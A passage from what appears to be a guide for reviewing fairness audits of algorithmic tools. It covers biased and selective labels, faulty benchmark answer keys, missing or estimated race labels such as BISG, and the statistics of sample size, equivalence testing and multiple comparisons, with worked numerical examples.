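| Callback rates equalised | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

The middle two rows describe the same training method. An auditor who used the employers' decisions as labels would conclude that the remedy had worked, and that the model even slightly favoured older applicants. On the repaired labels, the model still favours younger applicants. The corresponding gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which is the disparity of about 10% reported in the paper's abstract. When the researchers roughly doubled the discrimination in the data, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on the unrepaired labels and +13.3 on the repaired ones.

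Randomised applications provide better ground truth than ordinary hiring records because the experimenters control the applicants' qualifications. In ordinary records, younger applicants might get more callbacks because they are better qualified. In randomised applications, the age groups have comparable qualifications by design, so a fair employer would call them back at the same rate on average.

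The experiment shows how many labels to change, but a model is used to choose whose. That choice affects the result, because the false positive rate depends on whether the audited tool called back the people whose labels changed. According to the text, the procedure changes the labels that discrimination most likely influenced, but among older applicants the printed steps pick those with the *smallest* estimated benefit from being young. This may be a misprint, and a reviewer could check the public code. I trust the direction of the finding more than the 4.2 or the 9.5.

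The data also can't show which applicants would have done the job well, because the applicants are fictitious and never start work. The experiment covers only age discrimination in four kinds of job, and it records nothing after the callback. An auditor with access to the tool can avoid the label problem by submitting matched résumés to it and comparing selection rates. This shows whether age changes the tool's decisions, but not whether the tool picks good employees.

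To test for this fault, a reviewer should ask who produced each label and whether that person could see or guess the applicant's group. The auditor can then remove names, dates and other clues to the group from a random sample of applications and have new assessors judge them. If the new assessors reverse the original decisions more often for one group, the labels are probably biased. Where possible, the auditor should use an outcome that doesn't depend on a manager's opinion, such as whether a delivery driver had accidents.

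### Outcomes known only for approved people

A bank learns whether a borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An auditor may have the rejected applicants' complete application forms, but not their outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the accuracy and fairness of lending algorithms for all applicants. Courts likewise don't learn whether the people they deny bail would have reoffended if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if those people would not have reoffended.

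Suppose a bank's staff approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 500 of the 600 repaid. An auditor tests a new tool on these records and finds that it would approve 400 of the 500 who repaid, a true positive rate of 80%. Of the 400 people the staff rejected, the tool would approve 100 and reject 300.

| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 400/500 = 80% |
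| Only the 100 the tool would approve | 500/600 = 83% |
| Only the 300 the tool would reject | 400/800 = 50% |

The true rate for the first group could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. If the staff approved nearly everyone in a second group, and the tool's rate there is 75%, the auditor will report that the tool is slightly better for the first group, even though it could be much worse for them.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the reviewer has good reason to believe that no more than half of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the lowest possible rate rises to 400/700, or 57%. The auditor can also train a model to fill in the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. But a model trained on approved applicants may be wrong about rejected ones, especially if staff noticed something that isn't in the records.

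The reviewer should first check what share of each group has no recorded outcome. A large difference between groups is a warning, even if the measured error rates match. Better evidence comes from people who were nearly rejected. If the bank assigns applications to staff at random, and some staff approve far more people than others, the lenient staff's borrowers show how some of the people stricter staff reject would have behaved. A bank can also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, if it accepts some losses, but a court can't so easily release people at random.

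### Wrong answer keys

Language-model benchmarks often score answers against a fixed key, and ordinary mistakes in the key are common. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) checked benchmarks that test whether an AI system can turn a question into a database query. It found errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 items with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow. For example, one question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the answer key included kindergarten. The error rates also count ambiguous questions, so not every error is a clearly wrong answer.

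They then corrected a random sample of 100 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set and rescored 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order. The small sample doesn't explain the low correlation well, because the uncorrected ranking on those 100 items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set.

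Correcting an answer key doesn't always change how systems rank. In *From Small to Large* (2026), one AI reviewer looked for faulty keys among 612 medical questions and another defended them. Removing the 125 questions still in dispute raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. Wrong keys affect a ranking most when they affect some systems more than others, or when the best systems are close to a perfect score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), about half of the best image model's apparent errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

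In a safety audit, the grader may record outcomes incorrectly. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests in both English and Swahili, but the grader recognises 98% of the English refusals and only 85% of the Swahili ones. The auditor will report refusal rates of 88% and 77%, a gap caused entirely by the grader's errors.

### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct remedy is to recheck some of the labels. In the care example, the tool did not flag 550 people whom the records list as not needing care, but 100 of them do need it. If doctors examine a random 110 of the 550, they should find about 20 people who need care. Scaled up to all 550, that is about 100 people, which brings the tool's true positive rate back to 300/500, or 60%. The auditor should sample each group separately and include people the tool flagged. The doctors should not see the original label or the tool's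 decision.

Rechecking only the cases where the tool and the label disagree corrects mistakes that count against the tool and leaves those that count in its favour. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Yue and Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. But this method missed 51 of 85 errors that an earlier expert review had found. Checking disagreements is a good way to find errors to fix, but only a random sample can show how many there are.

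Even with a random sample, the estimated error rate depends on how well the reviewers spot errors. Epoch AI, a research group, had experts review a random subsample of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and reported errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released the following month, addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The reviews may have counted different things as errors, but the first one probably missed many.

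### Independent second labels

An auditor can roughly estimate how often two people mislabel cases by having them label the same cases separately. If each gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of cases and make the same mistake on 1%. Jin and Zhu's team had two people assess each item that their AI checker flagged, and all four researchers discussed any disagreement.

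Agreement between labellers is weaker evidence that the labels are right when the labellers share a bias. Two managers who both underrate older workers may agree on nearly every application. Two AI graders built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes too. So the reviewer should ask whether the labellers had the same training and instructions, and whether either could see the other's answer.

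### Sensitivity analysis

When nobody can produce better labels, a reviewer can still calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the verdict. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes an experiment in which flipping set fractions of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative had large effects on fairness. A reviewer can vary the assumed errors in validation labels in much the same way.

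In the care example, the auditor sees 300 people whom the tool found and 100 whom it missed. If the records omit a share *v* of the people it missed, and nobody whom it found, then

true positive rate = 300 / (300 + 100/(1 − *v*))

Suppose the other group's rate of 80% is right, and the audit fails a tool if the gap is more than 10 points.

| Share of missed people the records omit (*v*) | True positive rate | Gap | Verdict |
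|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points | Pass |
| 10% | 73.0% | 7.0 points | Pass |
| 20% | 70.6% | 9.4 points | Pass |
| 30% | 67.7% | 12.3 points | Fail |
| 50% | 60.0% | 20.0 points | Fail |

The verdict changes when *v* reaches about 22%. If the auditor estimates from a small relabelled sample that the records omit 2% or 3% of these people, the pass is fairly safe. If the estimate is 20%, the auditor should not report a pass without better records. The reviewer should also vary the other group's error rate, since two modest errors in opposite directions can change a verdict that neither would change alone. When no one can defend a narrow enough range, the auditor can still report how often the tool agrees with the recorded outcomes, but should not call that accuracy.

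## Is group membership known well enough?

An auditor may know what happened to every applicant without knowing which applicants are women, Black or disabled. Without group labels, the auditor cannot compare groups, even if the outcome labels are perfect.

Law is one reason for the gap. US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although they may for mortgages. US employers generally may not ask about disabilities before they make a job offer. Health plans lack race data on most of their members because the data are costly to collect and people fear discrimination, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, points out that employers have group labels only for applicants who choose to give them.

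The auditor can leave out the people without labels, calculate how much they could change the result, or estimate their group from other information.

### Leaving people out

New York City's rules for hiring audits require the first option. Auditors may not use estimated labels, so comparisons by race or sex leave out anyone who did not report theirs, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

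Missing group labels don't bias the impact ratio if, within each group, people who advance are as likely to have a label as people who don't. Suppose 200 of 400 white applicants and 150 of 400 Black applicants advance, an impact ratio of 0.75. If a random half of each group answers the question about race, the auditor sees about 100 of 200 white applicants and 75 of 200 Black applicants advance, and the ratio is still about 0.75. This holds even if the two groups answer at different rates.

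Suppose the employer asks about group membership again at interview and ends up with labels for 90% of the people who advanced and 50% of those who did not. The auditor sees 180 of 280 white applicants advance (64%) and 135 of 260 Black applicants (52%). The ratio becomes 0.81, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

People's reasons for not answering a question about race can also exaggerate a gap. Some Black applicants who expect discrimination may leave the question blank and also remove signs of their race from their résumés. If the tool penalizes those signs, it will treat these applicants better than Black applicants who answered, and the auditor will see only those who answered.

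A reviewer can look for this problem by comparing how often labelled and unlabelled people advanced, which the auditor usually knows. In the interview example, 58% of labelled applicants advanced but only 13% of unlabelled ones did. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 audits under the New York law, recommends that auditors publish results for people who did not disclose their group. Similar rates in the two sets are only mildly reassuring, since the unlabelled people may come from a different mix of groups.

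### How much could the missing labels matter?

Suppose a group has *applied* known applicants, of whom *selected* advanced, and another *x* people have no label. If *k* of those people belong to the group and *j* of the *k* advanced, the group's true selection rate is

(*selected* + *j*) / (*applied* + *k*)

Each extra rejected member lowers this rate, and each extra selected member raises it. The lowest rate therefore occurs when all *x* people belong to the group and none advanced, and the highest when all *x* belong to it and all advanced:

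*selected* / (*applied* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*selected* + *x*) / (*applied* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues divide both ends of the group's range of possible selection rates by the comparison group's rate to get a range for the impact ratio. For example, if 40 of a group's 80 known applicants advanced, and 100 of 200 advanced in the comparison group, the reported ratio is 1.0. If another 40 applicants have no group label, the possible ratios are as follows.

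| What the reviewer assumes about the 40 | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40/120 to 80/120 | 0.67 to 1.33 |
| 20 of them advanced | 40/100 to 60/100 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| They have the same mix of groups as the known applicants, so about 11 belong to this group | 40/91 to 51/91 | 0.88 to 1.12 |

A ratio of 1.33 would mean that the comparison group is the disadvantaged one, with a ratio of 0.75.

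The first row is very pessimistic, because it assumes that all 40 people belong to one group and had the same result. It also can't hold for several groups at once, since the same 40 people cannot all be Black and all be Asian. The second row needs no assumption if the auditor has the tool's decisions. The third is easy to calculate but harder to defend, because Gerchick and colleagues concluded from earlier research that people who withhold their group probably differ from those who give it. It cut the share of New York ratios that could fall below 0.8 from 70% to 28%.

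A reviewer can instead work out what would change the verdict. With the comparison rate fixed at 0.5, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if more than 20 of the 40 belong to the group and were rejected, which is impossible if exactly 20 advanced. But if the 20 who advanced all belong to the comparison group and the 20 who were rejected all belong to the other, the comparison rate rises to 120/220 and the ratio falls to 0.73. The reviewer should therefore vary both groups' rates together.

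Missing group labels may matter less than other weaknesses. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) describes tests in which hiding some of the labels changed an audit's recommendation less often than an ordinary rerun did.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The best-known way to estimate labels in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

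P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / (the same product summed over all races)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 4 in 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain area. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73%.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) lists reasons why this assumption fails: relatives live near each other, some surnames are more common among the wealthy, and Indian and Chinese Americans, whom the census counts together as Asian, have different surnames and live in different places.

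BISG predicts race well for large groups. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, cite AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC falls to 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

Even when most group labels are accurate, random mistakes shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants advance, but 20% of the people labelled Black are white and 5% of those labelled white are Black. The auditor will measure rates of 44% and 59%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. But the mistakes are seldom random. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared estimated with self-reported race in North Carolina car insurance data. The errors varied with an area's racial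 make-up and economic conditions, so the estimated gaps could be too small or too large.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender and two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only where people live can assign everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group, which counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group A, or can weight each person there as 70% A and 30% B.

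| How the lender decides | True gap (A minus B) | Hard labels | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves B 10 points more often than A within each neighbourhood (80% against 70%, and 30% against 20%) | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Approves A 10 points more often than B within each neighbourhood | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

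The last row reverses the approval rates in the second. Hard labels overstate the gap in every row, though they need not always. Weighting gives the right answer only in the first row, where neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In general, its error in a group's approval rate is

error = −(average covariance of membership and approval among people with the same surname and address) / (group's share of the population)

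In the last row the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021, and group A is half the population, so the auditor understates A's approval rate by 4.2 points and overstates B's by the same amount. This is a problem for a fairness audit, because weighting understates the gap exactly when the lender favours A over similar people from B. But weighting works if the estimate of race uses every input to an automated decision, since nothing else can then link race to the result.

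Chen and colleagues estimated race from location alone for about 17 million real mortgage applications. They found that hard labels overstated the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The hard-label results also depended on the probability required to label someone. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%.

### Correcting an estimated gap

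Surnames can also help to correct the error. Suppose two surnames are equally common among applicants in one area, and all the applicants with these surnames are Black or white. The group with the first surname is 80% Black and has an advancement rate of 44%. The group with the second is 20% Black and has a rate of 56%. If surname makes no difference among people of the same race, the only rates that fit are 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a gap of 20 points. Weighting gives a gap of only 7.2 points.

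McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, built a method on this idea and tested it on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and the new method gave 48.5. The new method would be less trustworthy for a hiring tool that reads applicants' names, because surname could then affect the decision directly.

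Wastvedt and colleagues offer a method that also covers error rates. It doesn't remove the error, but it gives a range for it. Suppose a tool misses 300 of 1,000 patients with a disease and finds 700. BISG estimates that 20% of the patients in both sets belong to a certain group, which puts the group's miss rate at 60/200, or 30%. If the estimated shares are too high by *e*₁ among the missed patients and *e*₂ among the others, the true miss rate is

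300(0.20 − *e*₁) / [300(0.20 − *e*₁) + 700(0.20 − *e*₂)]

If both estimates are 3 points too high, the errors cancel and the rate is still 30%. If they can be off by up to 3 points in opposite directions, the rate could be anywhere from 24% to 37%. The reviewer should therefore ask whether BISG makes different mistakes for missed patients than for others.

The paper also derives a limit on the error in the miss rate:

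error ≤ (1 + estimated miss rate) × |1 − estimated share / true share|

Both shares refer to patients with the disease, and the true share must come from outside studies. If the true share is 21%, the limit is 1.3 × |1 − 0.20/0.21|, or about 6 points. The limit holds when *e*₁ and *e*₂ have the same sign. It is too loose to be useful for PPV.

In a test on women's Medicare records, Wastvedt and colleagues found that an osteoporosis tool's false positive rates differed between groups. When they allowed large BISG errors that were fully correlated with the tool's errors, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. They considered BISG errors that large unlikely.

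Kallus and colleagues ask what can be known without any such assumption. In the last row of the lending table, 77 people in the rich neighbourhood and 23 in the poor one get loans. Between 47 and 70 of the 77 must belong to group A, because the rich neighbourhood has 70 people from A and only 30 from B. Of the 23 in the poor neighbourhood, anywhere from none to all could belong to A. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 47% and 93%, which puts it anywhere from 6 points below group B's to 86 points above. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, the same approvals would put the gap between 44 and 64 points, enough to establish a disparity. An auditor who reports a single figure from a weak estimate of race is relying on an assumption, and the reviewer should ask what it is.

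Real group labels for even a small random sample would help more than most corrections. The auditor can use them to measure the errors in the estimates if most of the people sampled agree to answer. Simply predicting everyone else's group usually biases the result unless the predictions are highly accurate, according to *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024).

### Names in tests of hiring models

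Researchers who test hiring models can assign group labels themselves when the labels are missing. Webster did this by putting different names on the same résumé, as did Karvonen and Marks. But a name may also signal things the researchers didn't intend.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the files of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and changed names, pronouns and titles to match. They drew the names from North Carolina's voter file and kept the 20 in each category that most strongly predicted race and sex. To check that the models could identify the intended race and sex, they asked the models to state both for each applicant. In most cases, the answers matched more than 90% of the time. The eight models generally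 rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white ones.

That check shows that the models detected race and sex, but not what else they inferred. A first name can also suggest when someone was born or how wealthy their parents were. If the Black names in a test suggest younger people than the white names do, and a tool scores experienced teachers higher, the auditor may report a racial gap that is partly an age gap. The reviewer should ask for the results for each name, and have people guess the age, social class and race of someone with that name. If the gap disappears among names that match on age and class, race is probably not the cause.

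A name test can also miss discrimination. A tool that deletes names before scoring will pass, but it may still respond to other clues to race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from the files and could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

### Groups that disappear from the report

Even complete labels can be too coarse. If a tool advances 60% of Indian applicants and 30% of an equal number of Filipino applicants, an auditor with a single "Asian" category will report 45% and miss the difference. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) cites the criticism that BISG's six categories hide groups that face distinct disadvantages.

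New York lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that this often removed Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Groups this small can still include many people. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) cites a 2020 census category that falls below 2% but contains 48,117 women in New York City. Missing labels also create the most uncertainty about the selection rates of small groups. If one of two known applicants from a group advances and 40 people have no label, the group's selection rate could be anything from 2% to 98%.

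Reporting race and sex separately can hide how an AI tool treats combined groups such as Black women, a problem Tomar also discusses. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool advances 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 30 white men. The selection rate is 40% for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men alike, so the impact ratios for race and sex are all 1.0. But Black women advance at 0.6 times the rate of Black men or white women.

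The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* require auditors to state how they collected the labels, to justify any method of estimating them, and to list the categories they left out. A reviewer should also ask for the number of applicants and selections in every group and combination of groups, including those with too few people for a reliable verdict.

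## Can the sample support the verdict?

Even when an auditor has the right people, outcomes and group labels, chance can create or hide a gap between two groups. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. A reviewer should ask how often a gap that size would appear if the tool had the same underlying rate of advancing men and women.

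### Is the gap more than chance?

The usual check is the two-proportion test that researchers ran on each pymetrics position, which compares the gap with the amount that chance typically moves it. With a combined selection rate of 45%, it gives

*z* = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 1.42

If men and women had the same underlying chance of advancing, samples this size would show a gap of 10 points or more in either direction about 16% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit (equivalently, *z* is below 1.96), so the gap is not statistically significant.

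A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) = 10 ± 13.7 points

so the women could be anywhere from 4 points ahead to 24 points behind.

If the auditor had every applicant from last year, the 10 points are a fact about that year, and a vendor may object that there was no sampling. Any claim about how the tool will treat the next applicants is still uncertain.

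Both calculations also assume that the cases are independent. If an auditor gives a chatbot 100 prompts ten times each, the 1,000 answers provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the sample provides as much information as about 180 independent answers (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

Miscalculating uncertainty can reverse an audit's verdict. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) looks at audits that check whether a factor in insurance prices stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. The auditor fits one regression with the characteristic and one without it, then measures how much the factor's coefficient shifts. Both coefficients are estimated from the same prices, so when one is subtracted from the other, much of their error cancels out. The standard formula treats the estimates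 as independent and therefore overstates the uncertainty in the shift. Correcting the formula changed the result for 17 of 34 Illinois insurers from not significant to significant.

### How many people are enough?

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. If the tool's true rates for two groups are 50% and 40%, a test with 100 people per group has a power of about 29%, so the auditor will miss the gap about seven times in ten.

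Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning the sample. For two groups of equal size it comes to

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) / (gap − tolerance)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of flagging a fair tool to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For selection rates, *σ*² is rate × (1 − rate). The tolerance is the largest gap the auditor would accept, which may be zero. For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385. A version that uses the combined rate gives 388, so an auditor should plan for about 390 people per group, nearly four times as many as in the example.

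| What the auditor wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Selection rates of 50% and 30% | 90 |
| Selection rates of 50% and 40% | 390 |
| The same, with a tolerance of 5 points | 1,540 |
| Selection rates of 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| Selection rates of 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| True positive rates of 80% and 70%, if half of applicants are suitable | 580 |
| The same, if a tenth of applicants are suitable | 2,900 |

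Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. Error rates need more people than selection rates because only some of them count: an unsuitable applicant adds nothing to a true positive rate. The auditor therefore divides *σ*² by the group's base rate. On an income-prediction model, Singh and colleagues found that auditing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as auditing selection rates. For PPV, the auditor should use PPV × (1 − PPV) divided by the selection rate. (The paper's table has the true positive rate in place of PPV there, apparently by mistake.)

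Even in a large sample, a small group limits how precisely an audit can measure the gap in selection rates. With 900 men and 100 women, the estimate is only about as precise as it would be with 183 of each. Equal numbers aren't always best, because the most efficient split is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, *σ*. If one group's rate is near 50% and the other's is near 10%, about five-eighths of the sample should come from the first.

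The auditor should choose the gap for this calculation before the audit, based on what size of gap would matter. Putting the observed gap into the formula afterwards gives no information beyond the *z* the auditor already has.

### When the claim is that there is no gap

A vendor could report the example as "no significant difference between men and women", which many people would misread as evidence that the tool treats them equally. An auditor with 100 people per group would usually get the same result from a tool with a true gap of 10 points. Smaller tests are easier to pass, so a vendor who wants a clean result has a reason to test few people.

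To support a claim of no gap, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap. The test starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large, and the tool passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. The results below use a margin of 5 points.

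| People per group | Selection rates | 90% interval for the gap | Significant? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 40% | −1.5 to 21.5 points | No | No | Too little data |
| 100 | 50% and 50% | −11.6 to 11.6 | No | No | Too little data |
| 2,000 | 50% and 49% | −1.6 to 3.6 | No | Yes | Pass |
| 20,000 | 50% and 48% | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes | Pass, with a small but real gap |
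| 1,000 | 50% and 40% | 6.4 to 13.6 | Yes | No | Fail |

In the second row, the two groups have identical results, but the auditor still can't claim equality. At these rates, no tool can pass with fewer than about 540 people per group. A tool whose true rates are equal for both groups needs about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* proposes this test as the decision rule for insurance audits, with a verdict of "insufficient information" when the interval is too wide. It takes its margins from existing guidance: a 5% difference in price, from Colorado's insurance regulator, and a ratio of 0.80, which requires the interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. To have an 80% chance of passing the ratio test, a fair tool needs about 340 people per group if it advances half of each group, and about 3,100 if it advances a tenth. The paper's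 own sample-size formula can give too small a sample because it accounts for only one of the two limits. For a true gap of zero and a margin of 5 points, it gives about 1,240 people per group, and a fair tool would then pass only about 60% of the time.

The paper argues that the firm should have to demonstrate compliance. That seems right for a vendor that advertises its tool as fair, but an employer with 60 applicants could never meet the standard, however fair its tool. Failing an equivalence test for lack of data isn't evidence of unfairness. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors start by assuming the tool is fair, so that rejecting the assumption shows a fault. They suggest that internal teams may prefer to start by assuming it is unfair. A reviewer should check that the test matches the claim.

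The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight language models, with checks at 3 and 7, because the gap between those models and another tier was 30 to 48 points. That reason may be enough for choosing a model. In a fairness audit, the margin should be based on how the gap affects people, since a gap that is small compared with other tools' gaps can still keep many people from getting an interview. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval with the margin, which lets readers apply a stricter margin if they prefer one.

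### The largest gap among many groups

Audit reports often headline the difference between the best and worst results among many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this figure is too high on average, because chance raises some groups' results and lowers others', and the auditor then picks the two extremes.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for every group, and an auditor tests 100 people in each of 20 groups. Chance alone typically moves each group's measured accuracy by about √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. With 20 groups, the gap between the highest and lowest results averages about 3.7 times that, or 11 points. The auditor should therefore expect the best group to score near 95% and the worst near 84%, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them.

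| Groups | Expected gap, 100 people in each | Expected gap, 1,000 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 4.8 |

Comparisons between audits are also less reliable. An auditor who splits the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups will tend to find a larger gap by language, even if neither makes a difference. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, all six summary measures of the gap between groups were too high, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean.

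They offer a correction for one of the six, the variance between groups. If *Y*ₖ is the measured accuracy of group *k*, *n*ₖ is its size and there are *K* groups, then

corrected variance = Σ(*Y*ₖ − *Ȳ*)² / (*K* − 1) − (1/*K*) Σ *Y*ₖ(1 − *Y*ₖ)/*n*ₖ

The first term is the variance the auditor observes, and the second is the variance that chance alone would produce. In the example, both are about 9 squared points, so the corrected variance is about zero. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero.

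An auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the variance with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample from the data and recalculates the result. Redrawing adds a second round of chance variation, so the auditor has to subtract about twice as much, (2/*n*ₖ − 1/*n*ₖ²) × *Y*ₖ(1 − *Y*ₖ), with *Y*ₖ taken from each redrawn sample. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups of 50, 99.7% of the 95% intervals contained the true value with this double correction, compared with none without it.

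On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up just 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The corrected results don't show that the model treats the groups equally, because an interval that includes zero may also include large differences.

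The correction is also least accurate for the smallest groups. If a group has one member, *Y*ₖ is either 0 or 1, so the formula gives a chance error of zero when the real error is very large. Dividing by *n*ₖ − 1 instead of *n*ₖ fixes this for groups of two or more. Dropping small groups would avoid the problem, but the audit would no longer cover the people in them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes confidence intervals instead of single figures, so that readers can see how little the auditor knows about a small group.

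### Testing many groups at once

The same problem affects significance tests. If an auditor tests 20 equally treated groups against a fixed standard, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each group is tested at 0.25%, which requires a *z* of about 3.02. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but it requires a larger sample. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% with 80% power now takes about 730 people per group. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction from the pymetrics study is less strict because it allows a small share of the flags to be false.

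Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, sensibly suggest that an auditor who certifies groups as safe should use the stricter standard, since a false certificate can leave people exposed to harm. In their view, an auditor who flags groups for further investigation can tolerate a few false flags.

Corrections work only if the auditor counts every comparison. An auditor who tries ten metrics and reports the one with a significant gap has made ten comparisons. A vendor can also make a gap look insignificant by padding the list with groups nobody worries about. A result with a *p*-value of 0.01 stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for five groups, but not for six. The reviewer should ask for the list of planned comparisons and its date.

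### Bounds that hold for every group

Cherian and Candès calculate a limit on each group's disparity, such as how far its false positive rate could be above the average, instead of giving a yes or no. The auditor supplies a metric, an error level, a list of groups (which may overlap), and the model's predictions and the true outcomes for people outside its training data. In large samples, if the auditor sets the error level at 5%, there is a 95% chance that all the limits are right at once. A reader can therefore pick out the worst group without invalidating its limit.

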